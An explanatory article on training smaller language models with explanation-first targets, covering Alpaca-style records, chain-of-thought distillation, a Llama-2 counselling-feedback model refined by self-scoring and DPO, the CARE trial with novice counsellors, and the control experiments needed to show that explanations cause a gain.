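# Training a smaller model to explain before it answers: does explanation-style feedback improve fine-tuned dialogue systems?

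## What does it mean to train a model to explain before it answers?

Explanation-first training adapts a language model to a task using examples that give an explanation before the answer. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, the text the model should learn to produce.

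In answer-only training, the target output contains only the answer. In explanation-first training, it contains an explanation followed by the answer, and explanation-after training reverses that order. The order matters because a model generates each token using only the tokens before it, so it can draw on its written explanation when answering only if the explanation comes first.

"Explanation" is used loosely here for any text in the target that gives reasons for the answer. A rationale supports an answer with, for example, the worked steps of a sum or the facts that make "no" the right reply to a yes-or-no question. A goal explanation states what a reply should achieve at this point in a conversation and how to achieve it. A critique states what is wrong or right with a draft, and is usually followed by an alternative response, which is a better reply to replace the draft. Anyone can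 check the rationale for a sum line by line, but two experienced counsellors may disagree about whether the goal at some moment is to explore a person's grief, because that is a judgement. Most of the well-controlled experiments in this field concern rationales, so this difference limits what we can conclude from them about conversation.

Writing thousands of explanations by hand is slow and expensive, so developers often have a large model, the teacher, write them and then train a smaller model, the student, on the result. This is called distillation. In its older form, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities, but here it usually learns from the teacher's text alone. If the student improves, the cause may be the explanations themselves or just training on better-written text.

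### The Alpaca format

A standard layout for such examples comes from *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023), a model that a Stanford group released in March 2023. The group fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on 52,000 examples. To make these examples, they started with 175 instruction-and-output pairs written by people. They put samples of those pairs into a prompt for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, which generated new instructions and answers. The data cost less than $500. The first training run took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

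Five of Alpaca's authors then compared the two models' outputs without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca 90 times and text-davinci-003 89 times. The test was small, and the judges had built one of the models. According to the same announcement, Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because it was trained on text-davinci-003's short answers. A student model learns the form of its training targets as well as their content, so if every target opens with an explanation, the student's answers will too, whether or not the explanation helps it answer.

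According to Stanford's project page, each Alpaca record has three fields. The instruction describes the task, and each of the 52,000 instructions is unique. The input is optional context, such as an article to summarise, and about 40 percent of the records have one. The output is text-davinci-003's answer. A fixed template joins the fields into one text. It opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task", mentions the input if there is one, and continues with "Write a response that appropriately completes the request." The instruction and any input follow under their own headings, and the model's text begins after the response heading.

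The output field accepts any text, so a developer can put in it an explanation followed by the answer, without changing the template, the model or the training code.

Training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the target tokens a low probability. Conventionally, only the response tokens count toward the loss. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, define it as the average negative log-probability of all response tokens. The model still reads the prompt (the instruction and any input), but its predictions of the prompt tokens don't affect the loss. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, confirm that the original Alpaca project masked the prompt in this way. But PyTorch's *torchtune.datasets.alpaca dataset* includes prompt tokens in the loss by default, according to its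 documentation, though users can turn this off.

Whether the weight on the prompt matters seems to depend on how long the responses are relative to the prompts. Huerta-Enochian and Ko trained two base models on three datasets with ten different prompt weights, for sixty runs in total. On the original Alpaca data, where responses are on average 3.27 times as long as prompts, they found no significant relation between the weight and the benchmark scores. On a reworked set with responses only 0.08 times as long as the prompts, they found a clear relation, and a moderate weight did best overall. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models and report that the conventional loss never gave the best average score in any of 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best weighting beat it by 6.55 percent on average, but this somewhat overstates the advantage because they picked the best of 35 weightings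 using the same benchmarks that supply the score.

This complicates comparisons in dialogue, where the prompt contains a stretch of conversation and can run long, while the reply may be two sentences. Adding an explanation lengthens the response, so comparing an explanation-first model with an answer-only model using a masked prompt changes both the training text and the ratio of response length to prompt length.

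### Chain-of-thought, from prompts to training data

Giving reasons before the answer became popular through a method that involves no training. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the user places several solved examples before a new question, and the model continues the pattern with its parameters unchanged. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the intermediate steps to each solved example. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) describes this as adding a rationale between the query and the answer in each demonstration.

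In the best-known demonstration, a man with five tennis balls buys two cans of three balls each. The plain version gives only the answer, 11. The chain-of-thought version first states that two cans of three make six balls and that five plus six is 11, then gives the answer. The team wrote eight such demonstrations by hand and used them for all but one of its arithmetic benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models (PaLM is a Google family of models with up to 540 billion parameters).

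Chain-of-thought prompting improved performance only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and did worse than with plain prompts.

Because of this limit, researchers returned to training, where the idea had begun. Wei and colleagues cite work from 2017 that trained a model from scratch to write out its steps in ordinary language, and work from 2021 that fine-tuned an existing model to do so. They objected that both approaches needed good rationales, which were expensive to produce. Most of that problem went away once large models could write rationales on request, and by December 2022 several groups were using large models as teachers.

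Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, give the procedure in its plainest form:

1. Ask a teacher of 175 billion parameters to think step by step about a question and then answer it.
2. Compare its final answer with the known correct one, and discard the sample if they differ.
3. Store the question as the prompt and the rationale followed by the answer as the target, with an arrow between the two, and fine-tune the student on the result.

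Training on rationales did not improve results on every task, even in the paper that introduced the method. The paper's largest student model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored 33 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems, compared with 15 percent when trained only on answers. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 57 percent with rationales and 76 percent without.

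Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, changed the first step by showing the teacher the correct answer before it wrote its reasoning. This raised the share of GSM8K problems that the teacher got right from 60 to 79 percent. They found on inspection that most of the gain came from repaired reasoning, such as a restored missing step, and little from copying the answer. Their student, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, rose from 8.11 to 21.99 percent on GSM8K, even though discarding wrong chains left it with 5,337 training examples, compared with 6,725 for the answer-only model. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2023) applied the approach to smaller students, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. It reports that sampling many chains for each question was essential, which also means that the student trains on far more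 text per question.

As described, all of these recipes except the last depend on a filter that compares answers. This filter can miss bad reasoning because, as Ho and colleagues point out, a teacher can reason badly and still choose the right option in a multiple-choice question. Such a filter is hardly possible for conversation, since no answer key lists the correct reply to a lonely person. Someone, or another model, has to judge each example.

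Newer methods have replaced the original forms of both the Alpaca layout and chain-of-thought prompting. Developers increasingly store whole conversations in chat templates, which mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. *Custom Fine-Tuning*, an Alpaca tutorial for the Levanter training library, now carries a notice that built-in support for chat data has superseded it. Laboratories now train general-purpose models to reason before they reply. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe adding rationales as a near-default in fine-tuning smaller models, and point to OpenAI's o1 as a large model that uses them, chiefly in mathematics and code.

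### One exchange, two records

An invented example shows the difference. A man writes to a peer-support service, and a novice helper replies too quickly with advice. The explanation's wording follows the annotation guide in *Multi-Level Feedback Generation with Large Language Models for Empowering Novice Peer Counselors* (Chaszczewicz, Shah and colleagues, 2024). The paper's counselling-feedback model was trained on Alpaca-style records that put the goal before the alternative response.

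| Field | Answer-only record | Explanation-first record |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the conversation and suggest a better version of the helper's last reply. | The same |
| Input | The seeker writes that his brother has stopped returning his calls and that he must have done something wrong. The helper replies that he should drive over and ask him. | The same |
| Output | It sounds painful not to know why he has gone quiet. What has been going through your mind since the calls stopped? | The goal is to understand how the silence feels to the seeker before looking for a remedy. It would be better to reflect the worry and ask an open question than to give advice this early. Alternative response: It sounds painful not to know why he has gone quiet. What has been going through your mind since the calls stopped? |

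The first sentence of the explanation is a goal explanation. The second describes how to reach the goal and is also a mild critique, since it points out what was wrong with the helper's advice. The alternative response is identical in both records, so both kinds of student see the same good reply. Any difference between the two students therefore has to come from the 38 extra words (counting the label).

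Whether the user sees the explanation depends on the product. A chatbot that talks directly to the seeker would show only the reply. A tool for training helpers would show both, because a novice needs the reason as much as the example. In the training tool, a good explanation is useful even if it doesn't improve the reply, so the two products need different tests.

### The loss, and what changes at use

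Let x stand for everything before the response, r for the explanation and y for the answer, here the alternative response. Answer-only training lowers −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the reply after reading the prompt. Explanation-first training lowers the same kind of quantity for the explanation and the reply together. By the product rule of probability,

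p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

and because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, the loss for one example falls into two parts:

L(x, r, y) = −log p(r | x) − log p(y | x, r)

The first part is small when the model assigns a high probability to the recorded explanation, given the conversation. The second is small when it assigns a high probability to the recorded reply, given the conversation and the recorded explanation. Zhu and colleagues define their training this way, as raising the probability of the rationale followed by the answer, and compare it with training on the answer alone under the same settings.

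Each part is itself a sum over tokens. For the reply it is

−log p(y | x, r) = −Σ log p(yⱼ | x, r, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where yⱼ is the j-th token of the reply. Nothing in the formula says how much the explanation should matter relative to the reply. Every token counts once, so length decides. In the invented record the reply has 22 words out of 60, and well over half of what the loss adds up concerns text that a chatbot's user would never see. The share of the learning is harder to state. If every explanation opens with "The goal is to", the model soon predicts those words almost perfectly, and they add next to nothing to the loss from then on.

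Another design uses the same explanations with a different loss. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) trains the student on two separate tasks, giving the answer and giving the rationale. *Fact* (2024) applies this method to questions about pictures and writes out the two losses, each conditioned only on the question and the picture. In the notation used here, the losses are −log p(y | x) and −log p(r | x). Because the answer never depends on a written rationale, the student can skip the rationale at inference to save time. Any benefit must then come from how the rationale task changed the parameters. In explanation-first training, the explanation could help by changing the parameters, by being in the model's context while it writes the reply, or both.

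That second route brings a complication. During training, the r in p(y | x, r) is always the recorded explanation, which a teacher or a human expert wrote. The technical name is teacher forcing, where "teacher" means the recorded text, whoever produced it. At use there is no record. The model first writes an explanation of its own, call it r̂, and then writes a reply given x and r̂. Its chance of producing a particular reply y is therefore an average over all the explanations that it might write:

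p(y | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r)

To take an example with invented figures, suppose a student states a suitable goal in 70 percent of conversations. It writes a good reply 90 percent of the time after a suitable goal and 40 percent of the time after an unsuitable one. Given the expert's goals, it would write good replies 90 percent of the time. With its own goals, it does so in only 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75 of cases, so an answer-only student that manages 80 percent is the better system. A test that feeds the model recorded explanations measures only the second part of the loss.

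A model's own faulty explanations can greatly reduce its accuracy. Magister and colleagues used a program to recalculate each equation in their student model's written steps and carry the corrected result into the next. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 21.99 to 38.21 percent, which means the student had lost about 16 points to arithmetic mistakes in its own explanations, even though its plans for solving those problems were sound. No such program exists to correct a misjudged goal in a counselling conversation.

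Their recipe also creates another kind of gap, because the teacher wrote its chains with the correct answer in view. The training explanations therefore come from something like p(r | x, y), while the student has to produce them from x alone. They read as reasoning toward an answer, but the teacher partly worked backward from it. This may do little harm in arithmetic, since valid steps are valid in either direction. An explanation of why a reply suits a conversation is easier to make up after the fact, so a student could learn to state plausible goals without learning to find the right one.

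One remedy for bad explanations is to generate several and take the most common answer. Zhu and colleagues did this with ten randomly sampled rationales per question from their student model. The method works because different rationales can lead to the same number or multiple-choice option. Ten replies to the man whose brother has gone quiet would almost never match, so a dialogue system needs another way to choose among them, or has to use the first explanation it writes.

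## How did a counselling-feedback model use explanations, and what did its experiments test?

Chaszczewicz and colleagues built a counselling-feedback model that reads a conversation between a person in distress (the seeker) and a volunteer (the helper), then comments on the helper's messages. Peer counsellors often start with little training, and supervisors seldom have time to review what they write, so the team wanted a model that could do part of that review. The model's training targets put an explanation before the suggested reply. The experiments did not test whether explanations improve dialogue, although the design seems suited to that question.

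### What supervisors do with a transcript

The team first held four one-hour sessions with senior psychotherapy supervisors, each with over 20 years' experience, and asked them to comment on a transcript as if speaking to a novice. The supervisors tended to start with what the novice had done well, then go through the transcript line by line. When a message fell short, they explained what it should have achieved, named the skill that needed work and suggested another wording. One would ask the novice, "What were your goals in making these questions or suggestions or statements?"

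From these sessions the team drew up a scheme with five parts:

- a verdict on whether the helper's message is appropriate (if it is, no criticism follows)
- the goal text, which states what the message should achieve at this point and how it could come closer to doing so
- the areas for improvement, chosen from eight skills: reflections, questions, suggestions, validation, self-disclosure, empathy, professionalism and structure
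- an alternative response that serves the goal and improves on those areas
- optional praise for any of the same eight skills.

The goal text is therefore an explanation of the goal with a short critique. Chaszczewicz and colleagues told annotators in their guide to pick the single most important goal and write an alternative response that would achieve it.

The team first argued that including goals would help human learners, citing education research which found that people learn more from an explanation than from seeing the correct answer alone. The team later used the same text in training, to help the model write a better alternative response.

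### Building the training targets

The conversations came from ESConv, a public collection of emotional-support chats between briefly trained crowd workers. After removing chats that were off topic, joking or ungrammatical, the team set aside 400 for annotation, 150 for later preference training and 67 for testing. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted feedback on the 400, and two mental-health professionals, each with over ten years' practice, corrected the drafts. The resulting dataset, FeedbackESConv, is public.

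Before deciding to have experts edit GPT-4 drafts, the team compared the edited drafts with feedback that the experts wrote unaided. On individual messages, the two experts preferred the edited drafts 61.1 percent of the time and the unaided feedback 19.3 percent of the time, and otherwise had no preference. The average rating was 3.96 out of five for the edited drafts and 3.54 for the unaided feedback. The second rating is a useful baseline for the model's ratings below because it shows how one experienced professional rated another's work.

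The instructions for correcting the drafts listed faults to look for, including alternative responses that didn't match their feedback and feedback that relied on something said later in the conversation. GPT-4 could make the second mistake because it read stretches of conversation containing five helper messages at a time, so it often saw how the seeker had reacted. The student model sees only what came before, so any such feedback that the experts missed would teach it to state goals it can't work out.

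FeedbackESConv covers 8,179 helper messages. The experts judged that 3,458 of them (42.3 percent) needed improvement, and only those have an explanation, called goal text, and an alternative response. The goal text averages 36.6 in length and the alternative response 28.3 (the paper gives no unit), so the explanation makes up about 56 percent of the two together. For these messages, more of the tokens in the loss therefore belong to the explanation than to the alternative response.

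The student was Llama-2 13B, an open Meta model with 13 billion parameters. An organisation can run an open model on its own computers, which matters when the data are people's accounts of their distress. Even the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 could not follow the scheme's guidelines when prompted, so the team fine-tuned the 13B model for three epochs (passes through the data) on Alpaca-style records. A program split each conversation into segments by topic, and the input contained all earlier messages from the current segment and the one before it.

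An appendix explains that the goal text comes before the alternative response in the output "in order to guide the generation process", and the team cites Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought paper in support. That paper's gains came from prompting much larger models, so it gives a reason to try this order in a fine-tuned counselling model but isn't evidence that the order works there.

The sample output that Chaszczewicz and colleagues published with their code shows the full sequence. A seeker with bipolar disorder describes a recent separation and says they can't afford more counselling, and the helper asks whether hobbies such as jogging help. The model first judges that the helper's message is not "perfect" and gives an empty list of strengths. It then produces the goal text, which recommends empathy before any coping strategy, and lists two areas for improvement, empathy and suggestions.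 It ends with an alternative response that asks about the strategies the seeker already uses.

In this layout, the goal text comes after the verdict and before the alternative response, so this explanation can influence the response but not the verdict. That matters for the next stage of training, which depends entirely on the verdict.

### How the model scores its own feedback

A counselling tool can do harm through a few bad outputs even if its average is high, so the team set out to improve the worst cases. It wanted to do so without paying for more expert annotation, and found a way to have the fine-tuned model grade its own suggestions. The procedure uses the 150 conversations set aside earlier:

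1. Take a helper's message and sample several pieces of feedback on it from the model.
2. Put the alternative response from each sample into the conversation in place of the helper's original message.
3. Run the model on each altered conversation and record the probability that it gives to the verdict "appropriate". This is the sample's score.
4. Pair the sample with the highest score with the one with the lowest, provided the model gave the original message less than a 50 percent chance of being appropriate.
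5. Train the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred outputs likelier relative to rejected ones.

Stanford HAI's *Using AI To Train Peer Counselors* (2024), a news article from the institute that supported the research, describes this as a check on whether the suggestion fits the conversation's goals. The published procedure is less direct, because it doesn't compare the alternative response with the goal text written above it. A reply that ignored the stated goal would still score well if the model gave it a high chance of being appropriate.

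DPO works on whole outputs. For a conversation x, a preferred output w and a rejected output l, the standard loss is

−log σ( β [ log π(w | x)/π₀(w | x) − log π(l | x)/π₀(l | x) ] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this stage. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, which the team set to 0.5, controls how close the model stays to the copy. As in ordinary fine-tuning, an output's log-probability is the sum of a part for the goal text and a part for the reply (leaving out the verdict and the lists of skills).

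Training therefore makes the preferred sample's goal text more likely, along with its reply, even though only the reply was scored. If replies improve afterwards, the model may be choosing better goals, following its goals more closely, or writing better replies regardless of the goal text. The experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

The team checked the scores against human judgement. On 20 test conversations, experts preferred the higher-scoring sample 63.0 percent of the time and the lower-scoring one 8.1 percent of the time, with no preference in the rest. The score is therefore a reasonable guide to quality when the two samples' scores are far apart.

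### What the comparisons measured

The team compared the final model with the fine-tuned model it started from and with two intermediate versions. One was fine-tuned further on its own unscored feedback for the 150 extra conversations, to test whether more text alone could produce the gain. The other was fine-tuned further on only the highest-scoring samples, to test whether training also required the bad examples. Each model produced ten pieces of feedback on every helper message in the 67 test conversations, 8,090 in all.

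| Model | Mean score, all outputs | Worst 5% | Worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.968 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Plus its own unscored feedback | 0.967 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Plus its highest-scoring feedback | 0.971 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Plus DPO on scored pairs | 0.983 | 0.81 | 0.56 |

Extra text alone made no difference. Training on the best samples helped a little, and training on the contrast between good and bad samples helped much more. Most outputs already scored close to the maximum, so nearly all the visible improvement was among the lowest-scoring ones.

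These figures need some caution. The team used the original fine-tuned model to score all four models, but DPO had trained the final model specifically to produce feedback that gets high scores from that same scorer. Its score was therefore almost certain to rise somewhat, even if a counsellor would see no difference in the feedback.

Expert ratings are better evidence than the automatic score. The team asked experts to rate the worst 1 percent of outputs from the original and final models, and the mean rose from 2.61 to 3.16 on a five-point scale where 3 means "acceptable". Ratings of "very poor" almost disappeared. One author also read these outputs and found that the original model often suggested slightly rewording the helper's message without fixing the real problem. The final model did this less often. However, the team used the automatic score to select the worst outputs. Because the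 final model was trained against that score, it could produce bad outputs that the score no longer detects, and the experts would not have seen them.

The team also used 20 test conversations to compare the final model's feedback with the GPT-4 drafts that experts had corrected. The model averaged 4.10 overall and the corrected drafts averaged 4.35. Experts agreed in 90 percent of the conversations that the model's feedback would help train novices, and in all of them that the corrected drafts would.

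The ratings of individual parts are more relevant to explanations. The model scored 4.30 against 4.43 for its descriptions of goals and 4.33 against 4.45 for its rationales for the alternatives, and neither difference was statistically significant. It scored 4.03 against 4.38 for the alternative responses, which was a significant difference. With only 20 conversations, the test could have missed a real difference in the goal descriptions. Still, the model seems to have learned to explain what a good reply should do somewhat better than it learned to write one.

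### A sound goal and a reply that ignores it

One of the paper's examples shows this failure. A seeker agrees that a man is jealous and says she is tired of wasting energy on being angry with him. The helper tells her to let his problems remain his, and adds that he can watch from a distance, confused that taking out his dissatisfaction on her didn't work. The helper thinks she will feel "freed" of stress.

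In the poor output, the stated goal is to validate the seeker's feelings and offer supportive advice. The goal text calls the helper's message generally good but recommends more empathy and exploration of the seeker's feelings. The alternative response repeats the helper's message almost word for word, changing "freed" to "relieved", and adds no empathy or exploration. Chaszczewicz and colleagues comment that the goal was right but the alternative failed to follow it. The score was 0.12.

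For comparison, the paper includes a good output for the same message, which scored 0.97. Its goal, to validate the seeker's feelings and provide support, is nearly identical, but its critique differs, advising the helper to avoid statements about the other person's character and focus on the seeker. The alternative response leaves the man out. The specific criticism may have shaped the reply more than the goal did, or the model may have sampled a better critique and a better reply together, and one pair of outputs can't show which.

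The main comparison also can't show whether writing the goal first improves the replies. All four models in the table come from the same fine-tuned Llama-2, and all were trained on outputs with the goal text in the same place. The team never trained a model on the verdicts and alternative responses without the goal text, or with the goal text after the alternative. The table could look the same if writing the goal first had no effect on the replies or made them slightly worse. The comparisons are well chosen for the team's question, which was whether self-scoring reduces the worst feedback.

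An answer-only version of the model would have been fairly easy to add. Self-scoring requires only a verdict and an alternative response, so a model trained without goal text could have gone through the same procedure and test. Experts could then have rated only the alternative responses, since a model that writes no goals would automatically fail a rating of goal quality.

Deleting the goal text from the training targets would show whether writing the explanation helps the student model, but not whether explanations had improved the replies of its teacher, GPT-4. GPT-4 was prompted to write the goal text first and then an alternative that served that goal, so an explanation would already have shaped the replies that remained.

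### The CARE trial

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether the feedback helps people. The trial tested CARE, a website where novices practise on simulated patients and receive comments from the self-improved Llama-2 model. A different model, from OpenAI, plays the patients. Experienced counsellors helped write its prompts, which instruct it to resist advice and be slow to open up.

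The trial had 94 participants from the United States and the United Kingdom, all with less than a year of counselling-related experience. Each read a short tutorial, chatted with one simulated patient for 10 minutes, practised with a second for 20, and then chatted with a third for 10. A randomly chosen group received feedback during the 20-minute practice. They could read it at any time after sending a message, and the experimenter reminded them to do so.

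To measure skill, the team trained classifiers to label each message in the first and last chats. The training data came mostly from FeedbackESConv, which the team recast as 16 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message shows a strong use of empathy. This second use of the dataset keeps the skill labels but leaves out the goal text and the alternative responses. The figures below show how the percentage of messages with each label changed from the first chat to the last.

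| Label | Practice only | Practice plus feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 | 15 (p = 0.001) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 | 2.3 (p = 0.323) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 | 4.1 (p = 0.296) |
| Suggestions needing improvement | −5.9 | −5.5 | 0.4 (p = 0.910) |

Feedback clearly affected empathy, on which the two groups differed by 0.72 standard deviations. Nearly two-thirds of that difference came from a decline in the practice-only group. Louie and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline: the simulated patients didn't respond differently to empathy, so it went unrewarded, and the last patient was less forthcoming about emotions. Both groups met the same patients, so feedback seems to have prevented the decline that occurred with practice alone. Inappropriate suggestions fell about equally in both groups, probably because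 the patients kept resisting advice.

The evidence on reflections and questions is weaker than the paper's summary implies. According to the summary, the feedback group improved and the other group did not, but the direct comparison between the groups shows no significant difference for either skill. The feedback group's own gains (p = 0.034 for reflections and 0.018 for questions) are also not significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons. The team planned 21 comparisons and adjusted for them with a standard procedure, which puts the cut-off below 0.018 when applied to the published p-values.

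The measurement is also partly circular, because the model that gave the feedback and the classifiers that graded the participants were both trained on FeedbackESConv. A participant who learned to follow the advice in that dataset would score higher even if seekers noticed no difference. The team reduced this risk by having three counselling experts label 370 messages from the trial, then using those labels to tune and check the classifiers. But the outcome is still how participants behave towards a simulated patient minutes after practice, and nobody has yet shown in this trial's setting that the skill lasts or helps a real person.

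Participants in the feedback group received the verdict, skill labels, goal text and alternative response together. The trial compared this package with no feedback, so it can't show what the explanations contributed. That would require another group that saw the alternatives without the goal text. In one separate analysis, participants who saw more alternatives with strong empathy showed more empathy in the last chat, after adjusting for their empathy in the first. The same relation did not appear for reflections or questions. The trial did not randomize how many of these alternatives each participant saw, and there is no matching analysis for the goal text.

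In interviews, participants said they used the alternatives to find warmer wording or to get out of a conversation that was going in circles. Others said the feedback made them reflect on their approach even when they disagreed with it. Some found the feedback discouraging. One received criticism on six of seven messages and felt that nothing would ever be right. Another complained that a suggestion was "exactly the same thing I've said... just different words", the same fault the developers had found in the model's worst outputs.

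## What experiment would show that the explanations cause a gain?

Suppose a team trains two models on the same counselling records, one with the goal text before each reply and one without it, and experts who see only the replies prefer the first model's. The goal text must have made the difference, but the team still wouldn't know whether its meaning mattered or whether any 38 words in the same place would have worked as well. Many comparisons are less controlled, because the two models also learn from different teachers or examples.

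### Six accounts of the same gain

The usual justification for the method is that the model conditions its reply on the explanation it has just written. For example, after writing that the seeker needs to explore the silence before looking for a remedy, the model is more likely to ask an open question than to give advice. If this is right, the gain depends on the explanation's content, which has to be about the specific conversation.

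An explanation also lets the model do more computation before it replies. A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, and each new token can use the calculations done for earlier ones, so extra words add calculation whatever they mean. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that some large models answer certain questions better when meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, separates the question from the answer.

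The explanations may instead help only during training. Learning to predict the goal text could teach a model which features of a conversation matter, and this could improve its replies even if it never writes a goal after training. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) call this an "enriched training signal" in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* relies on this signal. It trains the student to write either the answer or the rationale, depending on a prefix on the input, and a weight in the loss sets how much the rationale counts.

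In a weaker version of this account, the explanations could help without teaching the model anything useful. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025), a study in which a model was trained to rate conversations, suggests that the extra text may act as regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting its training examples too closely. A model that also has to predict 38 other words may be less likely to memorise the replies, and fairly arbitrary words might be enough to have this effect.

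The other three accounts concern how researchers set up the comparison. A large model usually writes the explanations, so they may add knowledge that the original training data lacked. Filtering may leave the explanation-first model with better examples. Judges may prefer its outputs because they are longer or more polished.

### One record, changed nine ways

The table shows each control applied to the record of the man whose brother has stopped returning his calls. "Gain" means the advantage over an answer-only model. For rows 1–5 and 8, the team trains a new model on the altered records. For rows 6 and 7, it reuses the model trained on real explanations and changes only what that model reads before replying.

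| Control | The counselling record | What each account predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only, same replies | "It sounds painful not to know why he has gone quiet…" | Content, computation or training signal: explanation-first training does better. Better replies from the teacher, or filtering: the two models tie |
| Explanation-after | The reply, then "The goal is to understand how the silence feels…" | Training signal: the gain stays. Content or computation: it disappears |
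| Blank text of equal length | Placeholder tokens in place of the explanation, then the reply | Computation: the gain stays. Content or training signal: it disappears |
| Shuffled words | "Silence the remedy to goal feels how…", then the reply | Computation or regularisation: the gain stays. Content: it disappears |
| Swapped explanation | "The goal is to help the seeker plan her first week in a new job…", then the reply | Computation or regularisation: the gain stays. Content: it disappears |
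| Wrong explanation, supplied at test | "The goal is to persuade the seeker to confront his brother today…" | Content: the model's replies get worse. Computation or training signal: they hardly change |
| Human-written explanation, supplied at test | An expert's goal text for this conversation | Content: replies improve if the expert's text is better than the model's own. Computation or training signal: they hardly change |
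| Same teacher, examples and token count | One teacher writes both versions of every record, and both models train on equal amounts of text | Teacher, filtering or sheer quantity of text: the gain disappears. Other accounts: it stays |
| Reply judged alone | Judges see only the replies, in the same format and at similar length | Judges' preferences: the gain disappears. Other accounts: it stays |

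Several causes can contribute to the same gain, so a control may remove only part of it. Each control also has its own weaknesses.

Explanation-after training is the cleanest test of the training-signal account. Its loss for one record is −log p(y | x) − log p(r | x, y), where x is the conversation, y the reply and r the explanation. The first term is the answer-only loss, so the explanation can improve the reply only by changing the model's parameters.

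Replacing rationales with blank text tests only one kind of extra computation. Zhu and colleagues replace each rationale with the same number of placeholder tokens, which separates the rationale's meaning from the extra computation. Wadhwa and colleagues instead use a fixed run of tokens and vary its length. But a model that writes "six balls" can use that result in its next step, while a placeholder gives it no result to use. So even if blank text brings no gain, the model might still need the extra steps that real words make possible.

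Shuffling an explanation keeps its words but destroys their order. Shah and colleagues go further with five kinds of random text. The first uses words from a dictionary, the second uses words from all the explanations in the dataset, and the third uses only words from explanations of examples with the same rating. The other two draw on the same words as the second and third but choose common words more often. If words from the dataset help more than words from the dictionary, the task's vocabulary matters. If words from explanations with the same rating help even more, they probably carry information about the answer.

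A model trained with scrambled text before the answer must also generate scrambled text when it is used, and its output may degrade before it reaches the reply. A drop in quality could then come from that difficulty rather than from the loss of useful content.

A swapped explanation avoids this problem because it is fluent and has a normal style. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) states that if intermediate text helps by teaching a procedure, its benefit should shrink as the text becomes disconnected from the problem. The paper also varies the share of training examples that receive a mismatched text, so the test doesn't depend on one all-or-nothing comparison.

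The number of steps in an explanation can reveal how hard a problem is. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two swaps on computer-generated school mathematics problems. One replaces a problem's worked steps with those of a randomly chosen problem, and the other with those of a problem that has the same number of operations. If the two swaps gave different results, that would suggest that an explanation's length carries information even when its steps belong to another problem.

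Swapping is harder to do well in counselling. In their annotation guide, Chaszczewicz and colleagues suggest general goals, such as defining the seeker's emotions or finding possible causes of a problem. "Understand how the seeker feels" suits many conversations, so a random swap would often produce a good explanation. The team would have to swap between conversations that call for different goals.

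Using wrong explanations as a control raises a similar difficulty. In a pilot for the same dataset, three experts emphasised different things in their feedback on one conversation, yet each rated the others' work at least four out of five. An explanation that differs from the recorded one is not necessarily wrong, so experts would have to agree that a goal is unsuitable before it could serve as a control.

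It also matters whether a team alters explanations during training or at test. A model trained on wrong goals followed by good replies can learn to ignore the goals, so good replies from it don't show that a model trained on real goals ignores them too. A direct test is to give the model trained on real goals a wrong one. An expert's explanation supplied at test can give away the reply. For example, "ask what has been going through his mind since the calls stopped" more or less tells the model what to write.

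### When the teacher explains the gain

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback shows how easy it is to mistake the benefit of a stronger teacher for that of a better method. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. A strong model then compares pairs of answers, and preference training makes the preferred ones more likely. This second stage greatly improved open models. However, the first-stage answers commonly came from GPT-3.5, while the stronger GPT-4 supplied the feedback, so the second stage changed both the teacher and the training method.

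*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) separated the effect of AI feedback from the effect of the answers used to fine-tune the model beforehand. It kept the prompts the same and varied which model wrote those answers. The measure was how often a judge model preferred each trained model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, across 805 instructions. After fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise this win rate by more than 10 percentage points. But fine-tuning alone on answers written by GPT-4 or Claude matched or beat the two-stage result for every base model tested. When the same model wrote the answers and gave the feedback, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

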